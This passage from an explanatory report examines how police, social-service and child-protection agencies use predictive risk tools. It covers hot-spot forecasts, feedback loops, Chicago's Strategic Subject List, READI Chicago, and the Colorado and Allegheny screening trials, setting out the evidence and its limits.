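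These officers generally accepted ordinary crime maps, which use the same data as the forecasts. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that a map of past crimes shows part of what experienced officers already know, whereas a forecast challenges that knowledge. Several officers wanted to choose the squares themselves.

The officers' strongest complaint was that patrolling a quiet block let down the rest of their shift. Crews in the dedicated cars heard urgent calls on the radio that they believed they could not answer, and one pair cursed the project after each call. Crews were allowed to leave to back up a colleague who asked for help, but not everyone understood this early in the experiment.

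Some officers did find the cells useful. One who had worked in her district for years discovered streets she had never patrolled. Others said they talked to residents far more than usual and picked up information that way. These benefits came from patrolling unfamiliar streets or returning often to the same ones, which a supervisor could arrange without a forecast.

### Menus of activities

Philadelphia's map left officers to work out what to do, but some software also suggests activities. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, bought HunchLab and now sells ResourceRouter. In its fact sheet *Traditional Tools to Direct Police Patrols Have Limited Ability to Deter Crime* (2023), the company claims that ResourceRouter directs officers to the places at highest risk in each shift and offers them a menu of "light touch, non-enforcement activities." It also says the software limits how long officers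 stay, avoids sending them to the same place too often, and logs where they went and what they did.

A menu goes beyond informing officers and partly recommends a response. It could help a new officer who would otherwise sit in the car, and it lets a department encourage the responses it prefers, such as visiting shops instead of searching teenagers. But the fact sheet contains no evidence that officers follow the menu or that any item on it reduces crime. An officer sent to a high-risk block to talk to shopkeepers can still stop someone on the way.

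The log might be the most useful part. Philadelphia's police cars had no automatic location tracking at the time, so the researchers had to use ride-alongs to estimate how much time officers spent in the cells. With a reliable log, a department could randomly assign different activities to different cells and compare the results. Without random assignment, the log would mostly show which activities officers prefer in which kinds of place. A trial would also need enough crime to measure, which was a problem in Philadelphia.

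### Analysts who replace the forecast

In some police forces, patrol officers never see the software's output directly. Lauren Waardenburg and colleagues spent 31 months observing a Dutch police department as it introduced crime forecasts, and reported the results in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2021). The department had asked a group of intelligence officers to pass the forecasts to police managers in a usable form.

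At first the intelligence officers just passed on lists of the predictions, which did not work. They knew little about the algorithm or about police work, so they tried to learn about both. They came to understand better what the police needed, but could not work out how the algorithm arrived at its predictions. They began to interpret the forecasts, and eventually replaced them with their own judgement.

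The intelligence officers checked every forecast and could throw it out, but they had no way to tell a bad prediction from a good one that looked odd. The predictions they substituted may have been better than the algorithm's, because they drew on local knowledge, or they may have been worse. A department could only find out by keeping both sets of predictions and comparing them with later crimes.

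Crime forecasting also changes who has discretion. Bovens and Zouridis described discretion moving from front-line officials to software designers, but here much of it went to analysts who work between them. A police chief who wants to know why a patrol went to a particular street would have to ask the analysts, and an evaluation of "the algorithm" would be an evaluation of their judgement. If the department records only the final map, nobody will be able to separate the analysts' judgement from the algorithm's output.

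### Sending other services to the same places

Agencies other than the police can also use crime forecasts. In Pittsburgh, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a program that identified crime hot spots for extra patrols. The project had been on hold since December 2019, and in June 2020 Mayor Bill Peduto told a local task force on algorithms that hot spots might benefit from a social worker, service provider or outreach team instead of traditional policing. He proposed giving this work to a new Office of Community Health and Safety. According to Route Fifty's *One City Rejected a Policing Algorithm*, the mayor confirmed that police would no longer use the program and said he shared concerns about racial inequity. His office did not answer when the outlet asked whether the city had made any progress in converting the program to this new use.

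The university's institute said an evaluation found a 34% drop in serious violent crime in the hot spots, with only four arrests during the patrols. If that is right, the patrols worked mainly because officers were visible, and a social worker would have to reduce the violence in some other way.

A robbery forecast map shows where robberies are expected, but the people who commit them and the victims may live across town. An outreach worker who arrives at a bus station at the forecast hour therefore has nobody in particular to visit. A forecast whose locations change every eight hours is also a poor guide for work that takes months. Taylor and Ratcliffe similarly argue that police find it much harder to solve a place's underlying problems and build coalitions with residents when the locations keep shifting.

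Services that change the place itself are a better match for these forecasts. Risk terrain modelling, one of the methods that HunchLab drew on, relates crime to features such as bus stops and zoning, so it suggests possible causes as well as locations. If robberies cluster around a dark bus stop, the city can install a light. A feature that predicts crime may not be causing it, however, so the city should check whether robberies fall after the light is installed. Newark, New Jersey, has used risk terrain modelling with community groups.

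An agency that wants to direct help to people may need a different forecast. In 2020, the county around Pittsburgh was building one to decide which homeless people should get housing first. The forecast estimated each person's risk of four or more emergency-room visits, an inpatient mental-health stay or a jail booking in the next year. Those outcomes are much more closely related to what housing can prevent than a map of burglaries is.

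### How patrols can distort the next forecast

Pittsburgh's worry about race was partly about feedback loops. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, cites work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac showing that PredPol would mark predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hot spots, and warns that arrests there then become new training data. Los Angeles kept arrests out of PredPol's data, but other records that officers create can have the same effect.

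Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have left 60 crime records for A and 40 for B. The police have one car, which goes each day to the area with more records. Its officers find one crime a day wherever they go, and nobody else reports any. The car therefore goes to A every day, and after 100 days A has 160 records while B still has 40. A's share of the records has risen from 60% to 80% and will keep rising towards 100%.

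The police might instead choose the area at random each day, with chances in proportion to the records. Let n be the total number of records and p be A's share of them. A starts with np records and gains one with probability p, so its expected share after the next day is

(np + p) / (n + 1) = p

On average, A's share stays at 60%. This rule neither worsens nor corrects the original error, however long the patrols continue.

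In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) developed a mathematical model of the problem and proved why the loop occurs. They also linked its severity to the difference in crime rates between areas. In the example, if A really had twice as much crime as B, a fair share of patrols for A would be two-thirds. But even if police assigned patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the car would eventually go almost always to A, because each visit there would add more records than a visit to B.

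#### Do reports from victims solve the problem?

Defenders of forecasting reply that most records of crimes such as burglary come from victims, who call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose residents of A and B each report r crimes a day, in addition to the one that officers find. If the car always goes to A, then A gains r + 1 records a day and B gains r. A's share moves towards

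(r + 1) / (2r + 1)

With no reports, the share is 100%. It falls to 67% with one report a day in each area and to 56% with four, which is close to the correct 50%. If the police send the car in proportion to the records, the reports eventually bring the share to 50%.

Residents' reports only partly correct the loop when crime rates differ. Suppose A has twice as much crime as B. Residents report one crime a day in A and one every two days in B, and a patrol in either area would find as many additional crimes as residents report there. If patrols are assigned in proportion to recorded crime, A's share of patrols settles at about 73%, although its share of crime is 67%. Ensign and colleagues likewise conclude that reported incidents can weaken the loop but cannot remove it unless someone also corrects the data.

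They show how to make such a correction by changing only the software's inputs. One approach is to give less weight to crimes that officers discover in places they visit often. If the car spends three-quarters of its time in A, a crime that officers discover there would count one-third as much as one they discover in B. This works only if there is a record of where officers went and they visit B at least sometimes. It also doesn't correct for unequal reporting by the public, such as the possible bias towards wealthier callers in New Delhi.

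SoundThinking claims to avoid the problem by using only types of crime that the public usually reports, and by excluding vandalism, drug use and traffic stops. By the arithmetic above, that should help a good deal if officers themselves discover only a small share of the crimes left in the data.

The strength of the loop also depends on what officers do when they arrive. If the software counts drug offences, each visit may add several records when officers search people for drugs, but none when they drive through and talk to residents. If a marked car deters burglars, the patrolled area will have fewer reports than it otherwise would, so the next forecast may lead police to move the car elsewhere even though the patrol is working.

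## Lists of people at risk: services or enforcement

Some agencies rank people instead of places. Their software estimates who is likely to shoot someone, be shot or go back to jail, and staff then decide how to respond to the people at the top of the list. Chicago police used one list both to offer help and to select people for tougher prosecution. From 2017, another programme in the city also searched police records for men at risk of gun violence, but it offered them a job and therapy.

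### How Chicago built its Strategic Subject List

The Chicago Police Department began using risk models of this kind in 2012 and received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop them. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology wrote six versions. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version for RAND, a research organisation.

That version predicted who would be the victim of a homicide. It had only two inputs, first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. Both came from arrest records, and neither recorded whether the person had ever been violent. Suppose police arrested Andre and Ben together, and someone later murdered Ben. Andre then has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If police also arrested Carl with Andre, but never with Ben, Carl has a second-degree link. The software counted each person's links over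 five years, giving more weight to recent ones, and each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. Some people with many links had estimated risks thousands of times higher than the general public's. The developers considered such numbers unreliable and capped the score at "500+".

The department planned to list the 20 people with the highest scores in each of its 22 districts, plus anyone else who scored 500 or higher. Headquarters staff then adjusted the list using other intelligence, so it did not contain exactly the highest scorers. The final list had 426 names and went to district commanders in March 2013.

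The commanders received almost no instructions. The department regarded the people on the list as "persons of interest" and expected commanders to find a suitable response for each, if possible from its existing programmes against gang violence. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district. In seven districts, officers went looking for the people on the list, usually at home. In ten, officers made contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, especially if he was acting suspiciously. The other five did some of both.

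Senior officers did not pay much attention to the list either. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for their results, and more than two-thirds did not mention it. The software had picked out the people on the list as likely murder victims, but when senior officers did give advice, it included looking for ways to detain these people for long periods instead of arresting them for minor offences.

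### Letters, home visits and harsher charges

One district tried a more definite approach, in which the commander or her designee visited people on the list with someone from a non-profit organisation that coordinated services for former offenders. They told each person, or his family, that he was at heightened risk of being killed.

The police called such visits custom notifications and went on to make hundreds of them. According to Ferguson's *Beyond Data-Driven Policing* (2017), a senior officer usually came with a social worker and a member of the community, such as a football coach or pastor. They gave the man a letter describing his past arrests and the prosecution and sentence he could face if he took part in violence. The visit was also supposed to connect him with social services.

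A police notification visit could leave a person on the list worse off. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) cites a police order under which people who had received a notification, even those with no convictions, could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Saunders and colleagues could not determine whether people on the first list received services, and Ferguson argues that without funded services the algorithm "just became a targeting mechanism for police."

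Ferguson considers New Orleans a better example. The city used software from the data-analysis company Palantir to identify the 2,916 people most likely to be killed, and adopted 29 programmes, including mediation, job training and help for people leaving prison. Homicides fell by 21.9% between 2011 and 2014. But a gang unit also indicted 110 people, and there was no comparison group, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the services.

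### What RAND found in Chicago

The police were unwilling to choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. Some had scores as high as people on the list but were not on it because their district had many high scorers or because headquarters had left them off. The researchers gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrest history, contact with police and risk score. After weighting, the comparison group was equivalent to a sample of 273 people.

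The table shows the estimates for the following year. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common among people on the list.

| Outcome | Ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Arrest for a murder | 1.57 | No |
| Contact recorded by an officer | 1.48 | Yes |

The list therefore led to more police contact, but there is no good evidence that it protected anyone. Monthly homicides in the city fell when the list was introduced, but the decline had begun earlier. Saunders and colleagues found similar falls when they treated any of the previous six months as the start date.

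Only nine people on the list were arrested for shootings, against five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, they looked through the list for possible suspects. This would explain why arrests for shootings rose even though extra contact on the street did not seem to be the cause. Saunders and colleagues think it unlikely that the list somehow provoked more shootings, but they cannot rule it out, partly because the records had no shooting date for four of the nine. Headquarters had also adjusted the list using intelligence that may have identified likely shooters, and the researchers could not match people on that intelligence.

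The list may have helped to solve some shootings, if the police explanation is right, but it was a poor way to prevent murders. Only three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago that year were on it, so even perfect protection for all 426 people on the list would have prevented fewer than 1% of the killings. The evaluation also provides little evidence of what a good response could have achieved, because most districts hardly responded to the list.

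### How the scores spread, and how the programme ended

Later versions predicted whether someone would be a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. The inputs included age at latest arrest, arrests for weapons offences and incidents in which the person had been shot. The fifth version also counted drug arrests and gang affiliation, but the sixth dropped both.

Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, and by July 2018 almost 400,000 people had one. They might include someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour. The police had no identification number for a man who had been shot but never arrested, so he did not get a score. The models also counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

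All sworn officers could look up the scores. From March 2015, officers also mentioned the scores in arrest reports, so any outside agency that received the reports could see them. The sheriff's office had its own access, and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received scores. Yet senior police staff told the inspector general's office that no outside agency had access.

District commanders could use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme of "enhanced prosecution" of repeat offenders, but several police officials, including a bureau chief, believed the scores were only for custom notifications. One commander estimated that 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, whereas the police's own data identified 16% as confirmed members. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019.

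Federal funding ran out in September 2019, and the police retired the model on 1 November. They had no plan for running it without the institute, which had not given them the software. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended deleting the old scores from police databases and making sure outside agencies could no longer see them. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil-liberties group, said the police should never have used the models. Custom notifications continued with referrals from other sources, and people who received one could still face harsher charges.

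### A job offer for men at risk: READI Chicago

The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago, decided what services to offer before it selected anyone. Heartland Alliance, an anti-poverty non-profit, designed and managed the programme in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. Each man could get up to 18 months of paid work, such as cleaning parks, and attended group cognitive behavioural therapy three mornings a week. In therapy, the men learned to notice the automatic thoughts that can make an argument escalate, and practised responding differently.

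*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of the programme with 2,456 men. Outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred some of them. An algorithm found others by using police records to predict who would be arrested for a violent gun crime, or be the victim of one, within 18 months. A third, smaller group was leaving jail or prison. About half the men in each group got an offer to join, and outreach workers then tried to find them and persuade them to accept.

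The men were at high risk. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, 52 times the rate for Chicago as a whole. Many men were also willing to take part, and 55% of those offered the programme started it.

It is less clear whether READI reduced violence. The main outcome, which Bhatt and colleagues chose in advance, averaged three measures: being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. This average fell by 0.049 standard deviations among participants, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance 26% of the time if the programme had no effect (p = 0.26). Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, though this was also not statistically significant after correcting for testing three outcomes (p = 0.13). Arrests for other serious violence rose by 11%, but that estimate was very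 imprecise.

Bhatt and colleagues also weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society. By that measure, harm fell by about half (p = 0.03), and the benefits were between 4 and 18 times the cost of the programme. The range is wide because it depends on how much one values preventing a shooting. A city that cares mostly about shootings has some reason to try the programme again, even though the main result was not significant.

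#### Were outreach workers better than the algorithm?

| | Men referred by outreach workers | Men referred by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of gun violence | 9% | 14% |
| Started the programme after an offer | 78% | 37% |
| Main violence measure, participants | Down 0.13 standard deviations (p = 0.03) | No significant change |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | Down 79% (p = 0.03) | No significant change |
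| Shot or killed | Down 43% (p = 0.08) | No significant change |

The p-values in the table are corrected for multiple testing. The effects differed between the referral routes in a separate test (p = 0.03).

It therefore seems at first that an agency should let outreach workers choose. They evidently knew things that were not in police records, because among control-group men with similar predicted risk, those they had referred were generally involved in more gun violence later than those the algorithm had picked. They also looked for men who were "ready" for the programme, which might have helped them pick those who would benefit.

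The evidence for this is weak, though. Bhatt and colleagues said in advance that their subgroup tests would be exploratory, because the trial was too small to detect moderate differences. The fall in the number of men shot or killed is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Few of the men referred by the algorithm started the programme, often because outreach workers could not find them. The estimates for this group are therefore especially imprecise, and the programme may have helped them too. The researchers also randomly assigned offers but not referral routes, and men who already knew an outreach worker may have benefited more because of that relationship.

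The apparent benefit was also concentrated among the outreach workers' referrals with above-median risk scores, about a quarter of the men they referred. Men with similar scores whom the algorithm referred did not show the same fall in violence. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that people and algorithms may select better together than either does alone. A new trial could test this by having outreach workers choose from men with high scores and comparing the results with those of each method on its own.

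### Mental-health outreach in Johnson County

In Johnson County, Kansas, a crisis team from the county's mental-health centre could contact about 100 people a month before they got into trouble again. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes how the county used software to help choose them. The software combined records from the jail, ambulances, the police, the health department and the mental-health centre, and ranked people who had left jail in the past three years by their predicted chance of a new jail booking within a year. The county then limited the outreach to residents with a history of mental-health needs, about 8,000 people at any one time.

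Before contacting anyone, Rodolfa and colleagues tested the ranking on old data. The software used only the information available at a given date, and the researchers checked who went back to jail over the next year. In the last test, 82 of the 100 highest-scoring people did. This was 12% better than ranking people by their number of jail bookings in the previous year. An agency that cannot afford machine learning could therefore get much of the accuracy by counting bookings.

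The county also ran a field trial to test whether outreach helped. Outreach had the most effect in the highest-risk group, where more than half of the people went back to jail within a year. Outreach affected people's use of mental-health services, ambulance call-outs and involvement with the criminal-justice system. Risk was a useful guide to who would benefit in this trial, unlike in the trial of student-aid reminders.

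Another Johnson County programme uses no predictive model. Staff give people entering jail a short mental-health questionnaire, and case managers contact those with the greatest need within 72 hours of release. Johnson County reports that more than a quarter of those eligible were connected to mental-health services. LEO, a research centre at the University of Notre Dame, estimates that the rate of reoffending over 360 days fell by 9 percentage points.

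In *Reducing Re-Arrests Through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach*, Batistich, Evans and Phillips compared how outcomes changed when the programme began for eligible detainees and for detainees from outside the county, who were not eligible. This design assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, so it provides weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But if the estimate is roughly right, a questionnaire and a prompt phone call can substantially reduce re-arrests without a risk model. The model's main advantage is that it can find people months after they left jail.

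### Los Angeles: a plan that waits for the next case

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which prosecutes misdemeanours, wanted to help people who kept coming back with new cases. Its staff could recommend treatment or another service instead of an ordinary sentence, but often had too little time between booking and prosecution to work out a plan. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, built a model to identify 150 people for whom staff could prepare plans in advance.

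The model used records of cases from 1995 to 2017 to predict who would have a new case or jail booking within six months. In tests on past data, 70% to 80% of the 150 people it ranked highest did. This shows that most of the plans would go to people who were going to have a new case or booking, but nobody had yet shown that the plans would help them. Rodolfa and colleagues said they were assuming so, based on earlier research and discussions with the office, and that the assumption should be tested regularly once the programme was running.

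A plan would take effect only if the person came back with a new case. Someone whom the model wrongly flagged would never hear about it, so the error would mainly waste staff time. The usual objection to arrest data, that arrests are a poor measure of who commits crimes, is also less serious here because the office needed to predict who would be arrested or prosecuted again.

### Durham: a forecast that could rule out diversion

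Police in Durham, in north-east England, used a forecast when deciding who might avoid prosecution. Their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) used facts such as age and criminal history to predict whether someone would commit a serious offence (high risk), a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk) over the next two years.

The forecast went to a custody officer, who is responsible for people held at a police station. The officer could take it into account when considering someone for a programme called Checkpoint, but the officer, not the software, made the decision. Checkpoint was aimed at people at moderate risk. Offenders agreed to a four-month contract of support and conditions, and those who completed it avoided prosecution.

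A high score helped people get a service in Johnson County, but in Durham it could exclude them from one. HART's developers deliberately made it more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it, because they thought it worse to miss a future serious offender. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the public from the people Checkpoint accepts. But it disadvantages people who would have done well in the programme and whose risk was overestimated. Someone with an accurate high score might also have benefited from Checkpoint.

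### Does it help to separate risk from remedy?

Supporters of these lists can argue that a risk score does not imply punishment. A doctor can tell a patient he is in danger without blaming him, and can then choose a treatment on other grounds. Similarly, an agency could estimate who is likely to be shot and decide separately what would help him. This separation should protect people, because the agency can offer a man a job without having to prove that he has done something wrong.

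Picking the wrong person also matters much less when the programme offers support than when it leads to enforcement. By 2015, the developers of Chicago's model claimed that 29% of its top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Even if that is right, the other 284 were not involved. An unnecessary job offer to one of them wastes money, but unnecessary surveillance or a harsher charge can seriously harm that person. As Saunders and colleagues point out, an agency has to consider the response when it decides how many such errors to accept. It therefore cannot sensibly set the threshold before choosing the response.

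One objection is that whoever holds the list will use it for their own work. Chicago's experience supports this. The first model there predicted murder victims, and detectives used its output as a list of suspects without changing the code. In their Los Angeles study, Rodolfa and colleagues warn that the "wrong agency" could misuse such a system, and say they worked with the organisations involved to prevent this. But their list was for a prosecutor's office, and a future city attorney could use the same 150 names to seek longer sentences without making the model any less accurate.

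One badly run programme can't show how often this happens. Some of Chicago's problems also had ordinary remedies. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended written rules on permitted uses, access only for staff who need it, a record of which outside agencies can see the scores, and monitoring of how people use them. These measures would have prevented much of the spread, but they would not have stopped the police from using the score for tougher prosecution, which the department's own orders allowed.

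It is safer to choose the service first and give the list to an organisation that cannot arrest or charge anyone. Johnson County came close to this by having its mental-health centre do the outreach. But a police force that owns the underlying records can still build its own list. Preventing that requires a legal limit on what police may predict or do, such as the European Union's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling.

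Keeping a list from the police could do harm if the list names someone who is about to shoot somebody. Saunders and colleagues thought that Chicago's list might have helped to identify perpetrators, and some residents would reasonably want detectives to have that information. But detectives can investigate a specific threat or a past shooting without a general risk score. Saunders and colleagues also found no clear reduction in the number of people shot, so there is little evidence that police access saved lives.

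The consequences of turning down help also differed. A man who refused READI's offer missed out on a job and therapy, whereas in Chicago's notification programme, having received a visit could count against a man at his next arrest.

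## Child-protection hotlines: a score as advice to a team

At a child-protection hotline, someone has already raised a concern about a child, whereas Chicago's police software picked out people nobody had reported. Social workers see the score while they are deciding whether to investigate. The best evidence on the effects of such a score is the Colorado trial in *Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. The trial took place in Larimer County, according to a review of research on these tools by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

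### One report, from phone call to home visit

Suppose the teacher worried about the six-year-old with a bruise calls the hotline in Larimer County. The law requires school staff, police officers and medical professionals to report suspected abuse or neglect, and people with this duty make three-quarters of the county's reports. A hotline worker writes down what the teacher says, and the report usually goes to a team that meets the next weekday morning.

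The team consists of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor. Someone reads out the teacher's account. One member looks up the family's history with the agency and any contact with the criminal justice system, while another types notes into a shared document. The supervisor then usually opens the tool, which gives each child in the report a score from 1 to 20. If the boy has a 14 and his sister a 17, the screen shows the 17 most prominently. The team keeps talking until everyone agrees on a response.

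The score estimates the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. That chance is less than 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. The screen shows these percentages in a corner, but teams seem to have discussed only the score, which makes the difference in risk between a 15 and a 20 look smaller than it is.

The developers trained the model, a form of logistic regression, on about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014. Its AUC is 0.76, and most of its predictive power comes from the family's past contact with child protection. It does not use race, and it has no information about the bruise, because the text of a new report never reaches the state servers that compute the score. The social workers knew this from their training.

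The most urgent reports have no score, because the overnight transfer of data to those servers takes 12 to 14 hours and the agency does not wait for it if a child seems to be in immediate danger.

Teams screen in about 30% of reports. If they screen in the report about the boy, an investigator visits his home and fills in risk and safety forms within 60 days. The investigator, who has no access to the tool, decides whether the allegation is well founded and whether to recommend services or, in extreme cases, remove him. If the team screens the report out, it may still offer voluntary help or contact the police, but many families never learn that anyone reported them.

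### What the Colorado trial found

From November 2020 to March 2022, the trial randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to the teams or hidden. Teams handled the households with hidden scores as usual. Households kept their assignment if someone reported them again, and 42% of the children were reported again during the trial. In a similar Colorado trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues had randomized by team and day, so a family's score could be hidden one week and shown the next. This made lasting effects on children harder to detect.

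Grimon and Mills analysed 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. When a score was available, teams wrote it down in 73% of cases, though they may have read it more often. The researchers then searched statewide hospital records for the children. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. Their harm index averages the six counts after converting them to a common scale.

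| Outcome | Change when teams could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | 21% lower | 0.07 |
| Urgent or emergency admissions | 13% lower | 0.11 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visits | 12% lower | 0.34 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 44% lower | 0.06 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | 16% lower | 0.59 |
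| Assault or self-harm | 34% lower | 0.14 |

Children whom the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations above the others on the same index, so a change of 0.05 standard deviations is about a ninth of that gap. The improvement was concentrated among the worst-affected children. About 20 fewer children than expected were in the top 1% of the index, a fall of 60% (p = 0.004), although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The share of children with any hospital visit hardly changed, which makes it unlikely that families had stopped seeking care.

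The evidence is promising but not conclusive. The fall in injuries highlighted in the paper's abstract narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. Counting each harm-related visit once instead gives a fall of 13%, with a p-value of 0.10. All six estimates point in the same direction, but they are not independent, because one visit can count in several categories. The trial found no clear effect on new reports or removals, though it had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals.

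The Centre for Social Data Analytics, the research group that built the tool, also supplied the scores and the randomization data. Grimon and Mills did not help develop the tool, and their funding came from a centre at Princeton. A coding error by the implementing partner disrupted the randomization for a small number of children. The researchers adjusted for the error and excluded some of those children. Together with other exclusions, this removed about a third of the originally randomized children from the analysis. The two groups that remained were similar at the outset, but a replication by people with no connection to the developers would be valuable.

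The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimate that preventing maltreatment of 20 children would save the government at least $1.25 million, so the tool would pay for itself even if the saving were a quarter of that.

### How decisions improved without following the score

Teams screened in about the same share of children at each score, whether or not they could see the score. They also did not investigate more families overall. These results seem to leave no way for the tool to have helped.

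Suppose ten reports score 18 and the team can investigate three of them. Without the tool, members spend most of the meeting piecing together old records and pick the three families with the longest files. With it, they can rely on the score for the history and ask what has changed, so they pick three homes where a violent former partner has just moved back in. The team investigates 30% of the reports that score 18 in both cases, but it visits different children.

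Grimon and Mills looked for such a shift among the children whose reports were screened out. Randomization made the two groups equally likely to come to harm before the teams decided. Among screened-out children, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The teams apparently got better at recognising who did not need a visit. Visiting one child instead of another cannot by itself lower the average harm among all children, so the visits must also have done more good for the children who now received them.

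The investigators' findings support the same conclusion. Without knowing the scores, they found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited in the control group and about 11% in the other group. Nearly all of the fall in harm came from the harder decisions, the half of cases in which the team's notes contained words such as "unclear" or "unknown".

Teams with the score were also about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". The researchers grouped these words themselves, so this is only suggestive evidence about what the teams were thinking.

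There were good reasons not to visit every high-scoring child. The agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score in the year before the report, so another visit might have added little. State law also allows an investigation only if the new allegation would amount to abuse or neglect, regardless of how long the family's file is.

It remains unclear how much the number itself mattered. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any score prompted teams to think harder about a family's history. A trial could test this by giving some teams the score and others a one-page summary of the same records. If the summary worked as well as the score, an agency could get the benefit without a prediction.

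### Could the algorithm have decided alone?

The law prevented the researchers from letting the algorithm decide on its own, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. They ranked the control group by score and assumed that the algorithm would have screened in the top 30%, the same share as the teams. Its selections would have matched the teams' for only some of the children.

| | Team screened in | Team screened out |
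|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm screens in** | Use the harm that occurred | Subtract an assumed benefit of a visit from the harm that occurred |
| **Algorithm screens out** | Assume the child would have done just as well without a visit | Use the harm that occurred |

The assumption in the bottom-left cell strongly favours the algorithm. If visits help children, some of the children the algorithm would have skipped would have been worse off without one. For the top-right cell, the researchers tried a range of benefits, assuming that a visit would help every child equally, except that no child could have fewer than zero hospital visits.

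Even with this advantage, the algorithm did not beat the teams that could see the score. The teams did better for any assumed benefit below one standard deviation, which is about twice the gap between removed children and the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation" is therefore plausible but not established, at least for children's health.

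The comparison also covers only one algorithm, which does not use information about the current allegation and predicts removal rather than the benefit of a visit. Grimon and Mills calculated that a perfect forecaster of later harm, with the same number of visits, would do better than the teams with the tool if a visit reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation. A better algorithm might achieve some of that gain, but how much is unknown.

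A more modest proposal is to require a visit for the highest scores and leave the rest to the team. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom the team screened out later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A required visit might have helped them. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1 (p = 0.07 for the difference), so a requirement would have had much less harm to prevent.

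### Racial disparities in the trial

When teams couldn't see the score, they were much more likely to investigate Black children than others, especially when the children had low scores. Among children with below-median scores, the regression estimate of the gap is 43 percentage points, although the paper's text gives it as 60. The gap almost disappeared when teams could see the score. A low score may have made them question an assumption about the family.

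This is a large change, but there were only 170 Black children in the trial, and as few as 23 in some of the groups the researchers compared. The records also didn't list a race for 29% of children, and the main analysis counts them as not Black. The change is not statistically significant in the analysis the researchers had planned, which uses the full score instead of dividing children at the median.

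The tool's effect on gaps in harm is even less certain. In the control group, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children all suffered more harm than their counterparts, and the estimated gaps were 55% to 82% smaller with the tool. The p-values for these four changes range from 0.10 to 0.55. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result for the four, but that was due to an error in how the statistical software handled the variables, which the February 2026 version corrects. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a 2022 draft for a 56% narrowing of the gap between Black and white children in injury hospitalisations, but that figure should carry little weight.

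The algorithm-only comparison is more informative about whom the agency investigates, because it requires no guess about the benefit of a visit. Ranking by score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams carried out, with no sign that harm to those groups would have fallen further. The teams corrected for this, and having the score seems to have helped them correct their own treatment of low-scoring Black children.

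Larimer County is richer than average and 92% white, and it makes its decisions in groups. Larger teams reduced some disparities more, but the trial did not assign team size at random. It also cannot show how the tool would work for one busy person deciding alone.

### Allegheny County: from a score to a default

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, makes more than 80 screening decisions a day and leaves them to a call screener and supervisor rather than a team. The county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 and replaced it with a second version in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). The tool scores reports that the county may legally dismiss without an investigation, which were 79% of all reports in 2017.

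The original version of the Allegheny tool predicted both whether a child would be reported again and whether the child would be removed from home. The county later dropped the first prediction because people may call about a family again for reasons other than serious abuse. Unlike the Colorado tool, the Allegheny tool can use records from outside child protection, including criminal history.

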